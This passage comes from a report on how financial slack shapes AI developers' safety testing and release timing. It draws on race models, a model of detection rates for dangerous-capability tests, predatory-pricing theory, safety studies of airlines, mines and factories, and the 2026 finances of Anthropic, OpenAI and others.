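This result depends on the leader losing no customers to new competitors. The release date depends only on the ratio of the leader's sales to each follower's. If that ratio were always 7/3 (70% to 30%), the first release would stay at 4.6 months with any number of competitors. The result therefore holds only where newcomers take customers mainly from the followers.

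The model doesn't include cash either, but Qi suggests that well-capitalised developers have longer time horizons. If so, slack would lower the discount rate, though this is also an inference. The table shows the example solved for three discount rates, with both developers having the same rate in each case.

| Discount rate per year | Release without a rival | First release with one rival |
|---|---|---|
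| 50% | 13 months | 2.4 months |
| 10% | 29 months | 4.6 months |
| 5% | 37 months | 5.3 months |

Cutting the discount rate from 10% to 5% adds almost eight months to development when there is no rival, but less than one month in a race. In a race, slack that ties customers to their existing suppliers could delay release by more than large cash reserves would. If contracts and bundles reduced the first developer's share from 70% to 60%, the first release would come after 8.6 months instead of 4.6.

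Qi argues that patience also makes it easier for developers to keep a mutual promise to wait, as long as each can see when the other breaks it and can respond. Qi therefore predicts that well-capitalised developers will be more likely to make voluntary safety commitments, but does not test this systematically.

### Tests that fall behind

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models the tests used to detect dangerous abilities in AI systems. It places these abilities on a scale of danger, which runs from 0 to 10 in its illustrations. Testers estimate a system's danger as the highest level that any test has detected. In the model, tests can miss a dangerous ability but never raise a false alarm, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

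If tests have a detection rate of k per level, the chance of missing that a system is D levels past a danger threshold is exp(−kD). With k = 0.5 and D = 5, this is 8%. But testers may lack the resources to build tests for the most dangerous abilities. If the detection rate falls to 0.1 after the first of the five levels, the chance of missing the danger rises to about 40%.

Following earlier race models, including *Racing to the Precipice*, Bova and colleagues assume that investment in new tests falls as competition increases. They simulate what would follow, without testing the assumption itself. In the simulation, early spending keeps the tests accurate for a while. Systems then become more dangerous than the tests can detect, and the error grows quickly. The good early results could mislead people into thinking that they understand the dangers.

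The model includes investment in tests but not the developer's total funds. For financial slack to help, it would have to keep that investment from falling, and the model does not show that it would. Bova and colleagues list faster growth in funding and computing power as a threat to testing, because systems improve sooner and testers have less time to prepare.

A simple extension shows how large this effect could be. Suppose extra money doubles the rate at which a developer's systems become more dangerous, while its testers keep building tests at the same pace. Each level of danger then gets half as much testing, so k falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the chance of missing a system five levels past the threshold rises from 8% to 29%. The developer would have to build tests twice as fast to get back to 8%. Slack can therefore make testing less reliable even if spending on tests doesn't fall.

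### Accepting losses to outlast a rival

A developer can also use financial slack against its rivals. According to the old "deep pocket" theory, a rich firm can sell below cost until a poorer one runs out of money. The usual objection is that investors would lend a sound business enough to survive, so the rich firm would lose money without driving out its rival. Bolton and Scharfstein (1990), in *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting*, explain why investors might not help.

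Investors worry that managers will waste their money, so they threaten to stop funding a firm if its results are poor. The threat keeps managers careful, but it also gives a rival a reason to damage the firm's results. Bolton, Brodley and Riordan, in *Predatory Pricing*, add that investors often can't tell whether a price war or bad management caused the losses. Even if they could, proving the cause in court would be costly and uncertain, so investors can't simply agree to excuse losses that a rival has caused.

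Suppose a rich developer can turn a poorer rival's good year into a bad one by spending $2 billion on selling below cost. If the rival then loses its funding, the rich developer will earn an extra $10 billion later. The price war is worth it if investors always stop funding the rival after a bad year. To deter it, they would have to keep funding the rival after at least 80% of bad years, so that the expected gain was no more than $2 billion. But the rival's managers would then have little to fear from poor results. In Bolton and Scharfstein's model, the best contract balances deterring price wars against giving managers a reason to perform well.

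Access to money is central to this theory but not to the race models. The richer firm can cover its losses, while the poorer one depends on investors who watch its results, so each firm's slack matters relative to the other's. Bolton and colleagues say the strategy works only if the attacker has its own funds or much better access to credit than its target, knows that the target needs outside finance, and cuts prices in a way that hurts the target's results enough to put that finance at risk.

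A price below cost is weak evidence that an AI developer is trying to drive out a rival. Bolton and colleagues define a price as predatory if it maximises profit only because it weakens competition. They also describe legitimate reasons for selling at a loss. A firm may want customers to try a new product, or it may expect its costs to fall as it gains experience. A product can also become more valuable as more people use it. All three reasons could apply to AI models.

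The theory doesn't cover safety or release dates, so what follows about them is inference. A developer whose investors are watching its sales has a reason to respond to a price war by releasing its next model early. It may also cut spending that won't bring in revenue soon, which would include much of its safety work. One developer's financial slack could therefore lead another to shorten its testing. If the price war drives the pressured developer out, safety could then improve, because the survivor may have a larger lead and fewer competitors, which usually makes development safer in the race models.

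Slack can also protect a developer without being spent, because a rival has little reason to start a price war against a developer that could survive several bad years without new funding. The developer would lose this protection if it used up its reserves on a long delay, so it may be unwilling to spend them on more testing.

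## What studies of other industries found

In theory, slack can make a developer more or less careful, depending on the assumptions. Studies of airlines, factories and mines, which have long safety records, provide fairly good evidence that firms short of money become less safe. They provide only weak evidence that firms which already have enough money become safer when they get more, and some findings suggest the opposite.

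These studies measure accidents, injuries and defects rather than release dates, so they are better evidence of how careful firms are than of how long they wait to release a product.

### Airline profits and accidents

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) tested whether the operating margins of 35 large American passenger airlines predicted their accidents the following year, using data from 1957 to 1986. Operating margin is roughly profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue. The study counted an event as an accident if it killed or seriously injured someone or substantially damaged an aircraft. It controlled for flight length, each airline's experience, the share of flights abroad, the hazards of flying in Alaska, and industry-wide changes in safety.

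An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher could expect 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that is about one fewer accident per four million departures.

The link between higher profits and fewer crashes grew stronger when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years, so it can't be explained by lasting differences between airlines, such as some having managers who are good at both making money and avoiding crashes.

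The link was two to three times as strong at the smallest airlines in Rose's sample as it was overall, and she found no clear link at the largest. Accidents are so rare, at about 1.3 per airline per year, that this difference could be due to chance. She therefore also looked at incidents (hazardous events that stop short of an accident) from 1981 to 1986. An extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines, but slightly more at large ones. Airlines have some discretion over what they report, so the result for large airlines may reflect fuller reporting.

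Rose's study is weaker evidence about slack than about profit. She added working capital to her analysis, a measure of the liquid funds a firm has beyond its short-term debts. Medium-sized airlines with more working capital reported fewer incidents, but small and large ones reported more.

Phillips and Sertsios (2011), in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, found that airlines did worse on mishandled luggage and late flights when they were in financial distress, but better in bankruptcy than in distress. One possible explanation is that needing cash quickly harms service more than being short of money does, since American bankruptcy law stops most creditors from collecting their debts while a firm reorganises. Distressed airlines also priced more aggressively, which Phillips and Sertsios read as an attempt to raise short-term revenue and market share. A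 developer in the same position might release a model early for the same reason. But luggage and delays are a poor guide to safety, because an airline's service can get worse without the airline breaking any safety rule.

### Debt, cash and injuries at work

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury records from about 25,000 American workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 firms that owned them, for 2002 to 2009. When a firm's ratio of debt to assets was 22 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries per hour worked the following year, and injuries that kept someone off work rose by 6.5%. Injuries did not predict later debt, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the debt.

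The pattern for cash was weaker. Firms with more cash had fewer injuries than firms with less, but the link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself in other years. Cash-rich firms may therefore be safer for some other reason, such as the kind of work they do.

Firms partly choose how much debt and cash to have, so Cohn and Wardlaw also used three events that changed firms' finances for reasons unrelated to safety:

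- A law of 2004 let American companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
- Credit dried up from August 2007, which hurt firms that happened to have a lot of debt falling due.
- Oil prices swung widely during the decade, which changed how much cash oil companies had for their other businesses.

In each case, they compared the change in injuries at affected workplaces with the change at similar, unaffected workplaces. Injuries fell when firms gained cash and rose when they lost it. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that extra cash flow equal to 14.6% of a firm's assets (again one standard deviation) would cut injuries by 8% to 12%. The events involved much less cash. The tax holiday gave affected firms access to foreign profits worth about 4% of their assets, and their injuries fell by about 2.4%.

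The credit crisis result is the least reliable of the three. The firms with debt falling due were in different industries from the comparison firms, and injury trends in the two groups already differed before the crisis. The oil result comes from only 19 companies. Cohn and Wardlaw also had to infer safety investment from injuries, since companies don't generally track what they spend on workplace safety.

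Filer and Golbe (2003) had found the opposite, that firms with more debt break fewer safety rules. This would fit Jensen's view that debt disciplines managers. Cohn and Wardlaw object that the study's sample was small, that it did not compare each firm or workplace with itself over time, and that a firm can cut safety spending in ways that injure people without breaking a rule.

Debt also seems to make products less safe. *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) found that firms with more debt, or a higher risk of financial distress, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. Part of the evidence comes from two events that cut cash flow across whole industries, so the result probably isn't just due to indebted firms having worse products to begin with. Recalls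 are closer to the AI case than workplace injuries are, because a recall means that a firm has already sold something faulty. But firms can delay or avoid recalls, so the number of recalls is an imperfect measure of faults. And because both events reduced cash flow, they provide little evidence about what firms do with extra money.

### When business is good

A firm often has more money because its product is selling well, but it then also loses more income for every hour it spends on safety instead of production. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, separated these two effects in American metal mines between 1983 and 2015. They followed 16 metals whose world prices no single American mine can influence. When the price of its metal rises, a mine can better afford new equipment, but it also loses more income whenever it stops work for training or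 repairs.

A 1% rise in the price led to 0.15% more injuries per full-time worker in the next quarter. At that rate, a doubling of the price would mean about 11% more injuries. Inspectors also found more safety violations, including more that they attributed to serious negligence. Mines hire new workers when prices are high, and new workers have more accidents, but injuries also rose among people who had been at the mine for more than six months.

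To isolate the effect of cash, Charles and colleagues studied companies that own mines producing different metals. If the price of silver rises, a company with a silver mine can pass some of the money to its gold mine, where stopping work costs no more than before. For a given mine, a 1% rise in the average price of its sister mines' metals led to 0.021% fewer injuries, so doubling those prices would cut injuries by about 1.4%. This can't be compared directly with the 11%, because nobody knows how much of the money companies passed between mines. But extra cash did seem to make mines slightly safer when there was no added reason to rush production.

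Each 1% rise in the price of a mine's own metal raised injuries by 0.164% at mines belonging to a larger group, compared with 0.074% at mines that stood alone. According to Charles and colleagues, a high price gives mines a reason to hurry, but the extra cash does more good at stand-alone mines because they are more likely to be short of money. Mines in a group gain less from it because they can already draw on the group's funds. The difference between the two kinds of mine narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it needs confirming.

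The mines behave much like the developer in the testing model, which tests for longer when it has more assets and for less time when delay costs more. For an AI developer, a surge in demand for its own AI models is like a rise in the price of a mine's own metal. Money from a parent company's older business is more like money from a sister mine, unless the parent needs the new AI model to protect that business.

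### Close to the target

Firms may also take more risks when they are close to a financial target. Caskey and Ozel (2017), as summarised by Charles and colleagues, found higher injury rates at listed companies that only just met earnings expectations than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. A likely reason is that managers who expect to fall slightly short speed up production to close the gap, compromising safety. The study was observational, though, so companies that only just meet expectations may differ from the others in other ways that affect injuries.

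Madsen found a similar pattern in a study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, described in BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. Airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. An accident was 7% less likely for every 10% that an airline's results were above or below its profitability goal.

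This partly conflicts with Rose's findings. Both studies suggest that airlines doing unusually well are safer, but their findings differ for airlines doing unusually badly. Perhaps an airline far below its goal has less reason to cut maintenance because the savings would not be enough to reach the goal. The studies also cover different periods, and Madsen measured performance against a goal while Rose measured the profit margin itself.

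If Caskey and Ozel's finding applies to AI, a stock-market listing, like the one Anthropic plans, could raise a lot of money but also give the developer a new reason to rush releases. A developer with $50 billion in the bank can still fall $100 million short of the quarterly revenue analysts expect, and releasing a model two weeks early could make up the difference. A developer with only a few private investors might be able to explain the shortfall to them, though private investors set targets too.

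Lenders can apply similar pressure. When a firm breaks the terms of a loan, its creditors gain more say over how it runs its business. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that creditors then press the firm to cut costs, which makes its workplaces less safe. Jensen's argument for debt leaves out the possibility that pressure from lenders may reduce spending on safety as well as waste.

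### More money for firms that have enough

Most of the evidence so far concerns firms that were short of money or under pressure to make more. The tax holiday is more useful for the second claim because it gave cash to firms with very different amounts of debt. Cohn and Wardlaw report that injuries fell more at firms with more debt, and their estimates can be used to calculate the effect at any level of debt.

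| Firm's debt as a share of its assets | Estimated change in injuries after the tax holiday |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2% more |
| 10% | No change |
| 25% | 4% fewer |
| 50% | 10% fewer |

The average affected firm had debts of about 25% of its assets. A firm with no debt seems to have gained nothing in safety, and may have become slightly less safe. These figures are rough. In a second statistical model, the windfall improves safety only at firms with debts above 27% of their assets, rather than 10%. The estimates from changes in oil prices are noisier, but they also show more benefit for indebted firms and, in the main model, no clear effect at firms without debt.

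Studies of airlines found something similar. Rose found no clear link between profit and accidents at the largest airlines. A 1997 study by Dionne and colleagues, which Cohn and Wardlaw cite, found some evidence that debt affects accidents, but only at airlines that owed more than they owned. These results suggest that money improves safety up to a point, which may be fairly low.

A rich company can also underfund one of its parts. In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. Cohn and Wardlaw report that the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, put part of the blame on a decision not to replace a worn valve because of pressure to cut costs. BP was one of the largest and most profitable oil companies in the world and could easily have afforded a valve, especially as oil prices were rising. But a refinery has its own budget, and the safety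 specialists Cohn and Wardlaw interviewed repeatedly named budget limits as an obstacle. An AI company's safety team could likewise have too few chips for its tests while the company has billions to spare.

In *Is Slack Good or Bad for Innovation?*, Nohria and Gulati (1996) studied 264 departments of two multinational companies and found that innovation first rose with slack and then fell. They argue that some slack lets people try new ideas, but too much lets them keep bad projects going. If safety research works the same way, a safety team could also have more money than it can use well. But the study covered only two companies and measured innovation, not safety.

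*Missing Novelty in Drug Development* (Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou, 2022) studied drug companies that gained unexpectedly when the American government extended its health insurance for older people to cover prescriptions. Companies that sold more of the drugs older people take stood to gain more, and they responded by developing more drugs that were chemically unlike existing ones. Such drugs can be very valuable but are less likely to win approval, so the extra money led the companies to take bigger risks in their research.

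This didn't necessarily put patients at greater risk, because a drug company must satisfy a regulator before it can sell a new drug. An AI developer that spends a windfall on a more ambitious model doesn't face the same kind of check, so riskier research could lead more directly to riskier products. The study doesn't measure safety spending, which the drug companies may also have increased.

### How far the findings carry over to AI

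It isn't obvious which of these firms an AI developer resembles. A developer with large fixed commitments may behave like an indebted firm even if it has billions in the bank, and extra money could then make it noticeably safer. A developer whose parent company has a large, profitable older business is more like the debt-free firms, and the same sum would probably improve its safety less.

The people at risk are also different. Workers who know that a job is dangerous ask for higher pay, and injuries interrupt production. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each additional injury cost a firm about $99,000, although they advise against relying on the exact figure. Passengers, employees and insurers watch airlines' safety. Firms in these studies therefore had their own reasons to prevent accidents, but a shortage of money could stop them from doing so. An AI model may harm people who have never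 dealt with the developer. If a model helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers, the hospital can't demand higher pay as a worker could, or switch to a safer company as a passenger could, and the developer may lose very little unless a court makes it pay.

Easing a developer's shortage of money should therefore improve safety less where the harm falls on outsiders. It might do more to reduce the ordinary errors that annoy paying customers. The damage from the most serious harms could also exceed everything the developer owns, which is Shavell's judgment-proof problem. No firm in these studies faced a risk on that scale.

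Finances may affect safety more where regulation is weaker. The Federal Aviation Administration sets safety standards for American airlines, and Rose suggests that it may enforce them more strictly on the largest ones, which would help explain why their safety didn't depend on their profits. If so, AI developers have more freedom than large airlines to let their safety work rise and fall with their finances. But inspections don't remove the temptation to hurry. The law requires inspectors to visit each underground mine in the United States four times a year and each surface mine twice, and Charles and colleagues still found more violations when prices were high.

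AI developers also have a stronger reason to hurry than mining companies do. A mining company that stops work for a week can sell its ore later at the world price, and its customers don't become loyal to a competitor. If an AI developer holds back a model for a month and a rival releases a similar one, some of its customers may leave for good. The harmful effect of high demand could therefore be larger in AI than in mining, and the small benefit of cash from elsewhere could be harder to see.

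Extra money may also improve safety less in AI than in the industries studied. Many of the hazards in these studies have known remedies. A factory can reduce injuries by replacing steel cables with synthetic ones, which recoil less when they snap, and it knows what the new cables will cost. Testers of a new AI model may not know which dangerous abilities to look for, so doubling their budget won't necessarily halve the risk. Cohn and Wardlaw note that safety spending is easy to cut when money is short because its benefits come slowly and are hard to measure, and this is probably at least as true of AI.

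It would be hard to repeat these studies with AI developers. Rose had data on 726 airline-years (an airline-year is one airline observed for one year), which still weren't enough to settle whether profit affects accidents more at small airlines than at large ones. There are only a few leading AI developers, they have been selling models for only a few years, and the worst accidents that people fear from AI have not happened. For now, researchers have more to compare in developers' release decisions and safety budgets than in their accident records.

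## How large and how secure developers' buffers are

In other industries, extra money made indebted firms safer and did little for firms that already had enough. An AI developer's accounts help to show which kind of firm it resembles, but until recently outsiders could see little of the independent developers' accounts. Anthropic's became more visible on 26 October 2026, when it published the prospectus for its Nasdaq listing. Anthropic could pay for a long delay to its next model, but it has promised suppliers far more money than it has, and its customers could quickly withdraw most of its income. Other developers publish less, or belong to companies whose older businesses are much larger.

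### Anthropic's cash

At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, which it can quickly turn into cash. Together, these are close to the $141.1 billion it had raised since its founding, according to the prospectus passage that thezvi quotes. Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that it earned more than $1 billion in interest in six months.

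The listing nearly doubled this sum. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had received $91.6 billion from selling shares to the public at $83 each. It sold another $26.0 billion of shares privately to seven technology companies. Both figures are before bank fees and other expenses. Adding them to the June total gives roughly $249 billion, excluding what Anthropic earned and spent from July onwards.

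Money from selling shares is the most secure slack a developer can have. Shareholders who lose confidence can sell their shares to someone else, but they can't ask the company for their money back, and the company pays no interest on it. Some of the money Anthropic raised will soon leave the company, though, because the private buyers included Google, Microsoft, Broadcom and Advanced Micro Devices, which supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity and will get some of their investment back as payment.

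Announced funding is less secure than cash in the bank. In April 2026, Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic and said it would invest up to $20 billion more if Anthropic reached certain milestones, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). A month later, Anthropic announced a $65 billion funding round, $15 billion of which large cloud companies had already promised. Adding up announcements can therefore count the same money twice or include money a developer may never receive.

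A developer can also borrow, or sell more shares later. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and some of its debt seems to trade at a yield of around 8.5%, according to thezvi. Borrowing is possible but fairly expensive. Investors' willingness to buy shares can change within days. Before the listing, some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion in a week, after the company disclosed some financial details at an investor event (*Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, 2026). At the lower valuation, raising $100 billion means selling 6.7% of the company instead of 5%. Other companies were postponing their listings at the time because markets were unsettled.

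### Why an $80.7 billion loss used up so little cash

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.3 billion. Of that loss, $72.4 billion was a non-cash accounting charge, mostly on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If the whole loss had been in cash, losses at that rate would have used up the company's June reserves in about ten months.

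An invented example shows how the charge arises. A company worth $100 billion borrows $1 billion from an investor, who can exchange the loan for 1% of the company's shares, also worth $1 billion. If the company's value then rises to $900 billion, those shares are worth $9 billion. The company records the $9 billion as a debt and the $8 billion increase as a loss, even though it has paid nothing. Once the investor takes the shares, the debt disappears, and the cost falls on the other shareholders, who now own a smaller part of the company.

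The charge kept growing as Anthropic's valuation rose, and reached $94.3 billion for 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). It was part of a net loss of about $104 billion for the first nine months, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

Anthropic's operating result (revenue minus the costs of running the business) is a better guide to its runway. It was a loss of $693 million for the first half of the year. Thezvi puts cash flow over the same period at positive $3.9 billion, so the company was adding to its reserves.

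Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). One cause was a non-cash charge of $2.0 billion for a programme that matches donations. Without it, Anthropic would have made about $1.4 billion. The other was $5.0 billion of computing capacity rented at short notice, which the company said "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts.

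A developer that avoids long contracts can cut its bills if sales fall, as the invented developer Alder can, but it pays more for computing while sales are good. Financial Express' figures imply that Anthropic spent about $9.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, so short-term capacity made up around half of the bill. Short-term capacity is more expensive, but it is probably also what Anthropic could stop paying for soonest.

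### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's long-term commitments are several times larger than its cash. By 10 November 2026, it had agreed to purchases and leases worth $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, with payments running until 2045 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). That total excludes agreements without fixed amounts, under which Anthropic could owe another $150 billion to $175 billion (The National Law Review, *Anthropic’s S-1*, 2026).

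Earlier news reports gave much lower totals, such as $518 billion in September and $807 billion in October. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) explains that these two totals aren't comparable because they draw on different documents and combine firm commitments with possible spending in different ways. Anthropic also kept signing new contracts. At the end of 2025, it had only $54.6 billion in computing commitments that it couldn't cancel, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). A developer's slack can therefore change a lot within a year, even if its cash only goes up.

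Anthropic's October prospectus listed minimum payments of about $269 billion to three cloud companies: $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. A week later, the Google figure had risen to $121.3 billion. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (CNA, 2026) quotes an earlier draft of the prospectus: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." Similar terms apply to Amazon. That draft also listed about $161 billion in equipment leases related to the chip company Broadcom, which neither side can cancel unless the other defaults.

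When Anthropic's commitments totaled $895.4 billion, $213.8 billion of that was subject to conditions or could be terminated, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Anthropic can't easily get out of the other $680 billion or so. The largest of the more flexible commitments is probably its agreement to pay up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI, the part of SpaceX that develops the Grok models and is better known as xAI. From early 2027, either side can cancel that agreement with 90 days' notice.

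How much these promises reduce Anthropic's slack depends on when the payments are due. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion is due in the year starting October 2026, slightly more than the $68 billion Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. The company's other cash costs, including staff, sales and fees to partners, come to roughly $23 billion a year at the third-quarter rate.

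Suppose Anthropic holds back its next model for six months, its revenue halves immediately, and it cuts no other costs. On these figures, it would lose about $30 billion over the six months, or around 12% of its cash after the listing. It would still have well over $200 billion, so it could afford the delay. The invented developer Birch, whose fixed contracts were larger than its revenue, ran out of cash in the same situation.

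After that, the commitments grow. Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of them to fall due by the end of 2030, which leaves about $117 billion a year from October 2027 through 2030. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that the five largest computing deals will cost a similar amount, averaging $103 billion a year, once suppliers have delivered the capacity.

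| Anthropic's revenue from October 2026 | Shortfall in the first year | Shortfall per year after that | Cash runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the third-quarter rate | $26 billion | $72 billion | Late 2030 |
| Halves and doesn't recover | $60 billion | $106 billion | Mid-2029 |

These rough calculations use published totals and assume that Anthropic cancels nothing, raises no more money and keeps its other costs constant. They ignore interest and tax. They suggest that Anthropic can easily delay any single model by a few months, but that its revenue must keep growing. To cover its costs from revenue starting in late 2027, it would need to earn about twice as much per quarter as it did in the third quarter of 2026.

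Anthropic therefore partly resembles both kinds of firm in the studies of other industries. It has more cash than it needs this year, like the firms with little debt, but it also has large payments it can't avoid, like the indebted firms. Its managers may feel little pressure to release one model a month early but a lot of pressure to keep releasing models that sell.

### Large revenue that customers can withdraw

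Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion and then $17.0 billion during 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company kept about 85 cents of each dollar of first-half revenue after paying to run its models for customers, or 66 cents after partner fees and marketing as well. At that margin, revenue could soon give Anthropic more slack than investors' money does.

Very little of Anthropic's revenue is secure. The Indian Express reported that around 80% of first-half revenue came from customers who pay according to how much they use Claude. Some large customers have agreed to spend a minimum amount over one or more years, but others can cut their spending by using Claude less, without cancelling a contract or giving notice. Most of the remaining revenue comes from subscriptions, and customers can end many of these at short notice.

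Lost sales also cost Anthropic almost their full value in the short term, because it still has to pay for most of the computing capacity that served the customers who left. The company has said that demand has consistently exceeded its capacity, so it could probably sell the freed capacity to someone else now. That would stop being true if many customers left for the same reason, such as a better model from a rival.

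Anthropic's revenue is becoming less concentrated. Its five largest customers accounted for 36% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and 21% in the third, even though their spending rose from about $1.7 billion to $3.6 billion. If all five left, Anthropic would lose about a fifth of its revenue but still earn more than it did in the second quarter. Losing one big customer is therefore a smaller threat than it was in 2025.

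Having more customers doesn't make a developer's revenue more secure if they all respond to the same event. Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Thezvi thinks this was partly because some of its models compared poorly with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and expects a recovery after the release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September. He also mentions claims that usage is seasonally weak in the third quarter, which may have contributed to the slowdown.

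Anthropic's revenue from usage depends on new releases, which gives the company a reason to shorten testing even when that revenue is large. A developer that earns $17 billion a quarter from customers who can leave at any time has more to spend than one that earns $2 billion a quarter under ten-year contracts, but it may have less freedom to delay a release.

Anthropic also reaches many customers through competitors. In 2025, 47% of its sales, about $2.16 billion, went through the cloud platforms of Amazon and Google, which collected the money on its behalf. Business Standard reports that they kept roughly 16 cents of each dollar in fees. Both companies invest in Anthropic, supply it with computing capacity and develop rival models. If one of them changed its terms, Anthropic could face lower sales and higher costs at the same time.

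Two of the measures Anthropic uses to describe its revenue can make that revenue look more dependable than it is. The first is net revenue retention, which compares what a group of customers spends now with what it spent a year earlier. Anthropic's was about 900%, so a group of customers that spent $100 a year ago now spends about $900. That shows how fast they have increased their use, but not that they have promised to continue.

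The National Law Review gives Anthropic's formula for run-rate revenue, which multiplies usage fees for the past 28 days by 13 and adds a month's subscriptions multiplied by 12. A company with $5 billion in usage fees and $0.5 billion in subscriptions would have a run rate of $71 billion. If usage fees then fell by a fifth over the next 28 days, the run rate would fall by $13 billion, although the company would have lost only $1 billion of income.

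### OpenAI's reported figures

Outsiders can't make the same calculations for OpenAI because it hasn't published a prospectus. It has filed confidentially for a listing, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the share sale won't happen in 2026. Most of the available figures are analysts' estimates or come from news reports with unnamed sources.

OpenAI raised $122 billion in a funding round that closed in March 2026 and valued the company at $852 billion, according to Your AI Reference (2026), an anonymous news site. The amount is close to the cash Anthropic held in June, but it is what OpenAI raised, not its cash balance. How much of the money OpenAI has received or spent is not public.

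OpenAI's revenue seems to have been similar to Anthropic's in mid-2026. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) estimated in July that the two companies' combined annualized revenue was about $100 billion. Anthropic's annualized revenue in the second quarter was $46 billion, which would leave OpenAI with roughly half of the total. This inference is rough because it relies on an analyst's estimate and both companies were growing quickly.

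OpenAI expected to spend around $45 billion on servers in 2026, up from $17 billion in 2024, and about $180 billion in 2029. The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years* reports these projections, citing the news site The Information. If they are right, the March funding round would pay for almost three years of servers at the 2026 rate but only eight months at the 2029 rate. OpenAI's revenue might roughly cover its server bill in 2026, leaving little for staff and other expenses.

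OpenAI has also signed a $300 billion contract with the software company Oracle, and in early 2026 it increased its commitment to Amazon by $100 billion. The Decoder reports that Oracle's shares fell by 45% in the months after it announced the contract. Other things may have contributed to the fall, but it suggests that investors doubted the deal would pay off. If suppliers come to share those doubts, they may ask OpenAI for more money in advance, which would reduce its slack before it had missed any payment.

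Like Anthropic, OpenAI probably has plenty of cash for the next year and commitments it can pay for only if it grows fast. It also seems to depend more than Anthropic on raising new money, since Anthropic had spent so little of what investors gave it. By Acharya and colleagues' reasoning, this dependence would make a long delay harder for OpenAI to get through.

### Older businesses and protected markets

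Advertising brings in well over $200 billion a year for Google's parent company, Alphabet, and well over $150 billion a year for Meta. Advertisers pay to reach people who use Google's search engine or Meta's social networks, and very few of those people would leave because a new AI model was three months late. Among AI developers, Google and Meta come closest to funding their AI work with income from an unrelated business.

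Google also earns money from its rivals. Its cloud business had more than $460 billion in contracted future revenue in spring 2026, according to The Decoder, and a single deal with Anthropic accounted for more than 40% of it. If Google held back a Gemini model and customers switched to Claude, it would recover some of the lost revenue through its cloud business and its shares in Anthropic. No other developer seems as well protected against the revenue it would lose by delaying a release. But the Anthropic deal depends on Anthropic's ability to pay, which in turn depends on fast growth.

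Google's advertising income depends partly on AI. People who ask a chatbot a question may not search for it on Google, so Google needs good AI models to keep its search business. A few months' delay would probably make little difference, but falling behind for several years could be very costly. That risk could make Google hurry even though it doesn't need the money.

Meta's spending plans exceed even its very large income. In autumn 2026 it was trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, its largest share sale ever. A company only does that if it intends to spend more than its business brings in or wants a bigger reserve, so a profitable older business doesn't guarantee that a developer has money to spare. The parent company's money also may not reach the people who test its models, just as BP left a refinery underfunded.

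xAI gets its slack from SpaceX, whose rocket launches and satellite internet service face fairly few competitors. SpaceX's own listing raised $75 billion in 2026. It also receives money from Anthropic, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) puts at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, expected in December 2026. That would be $37 billion a year. But since Anthropic can cancel at 90 days' notice from early 2027, SpaceX will only be able to count on about three months of it, or $9 billion, at any time. It also has bills of its own, including a $40 billion deal to lease AI chips and servers.

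The arrangement links the two rivals' finances. If Anthropic's sales fell during a long delay, it could cancel to save money, and SpaceX, xAI's parent, would lose income. SpaceX could also cancel, which would leave Anthropic short of computing capacity when it might need it.

Chinese developers have a home market that their American competitors largely can't enter. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China, and the Chinese government requires companies to register chatbots before offering them to the public. A Chinese developer that delays a model therefore doesn't risk losing many domestic customers to ChatGPT or Claude.

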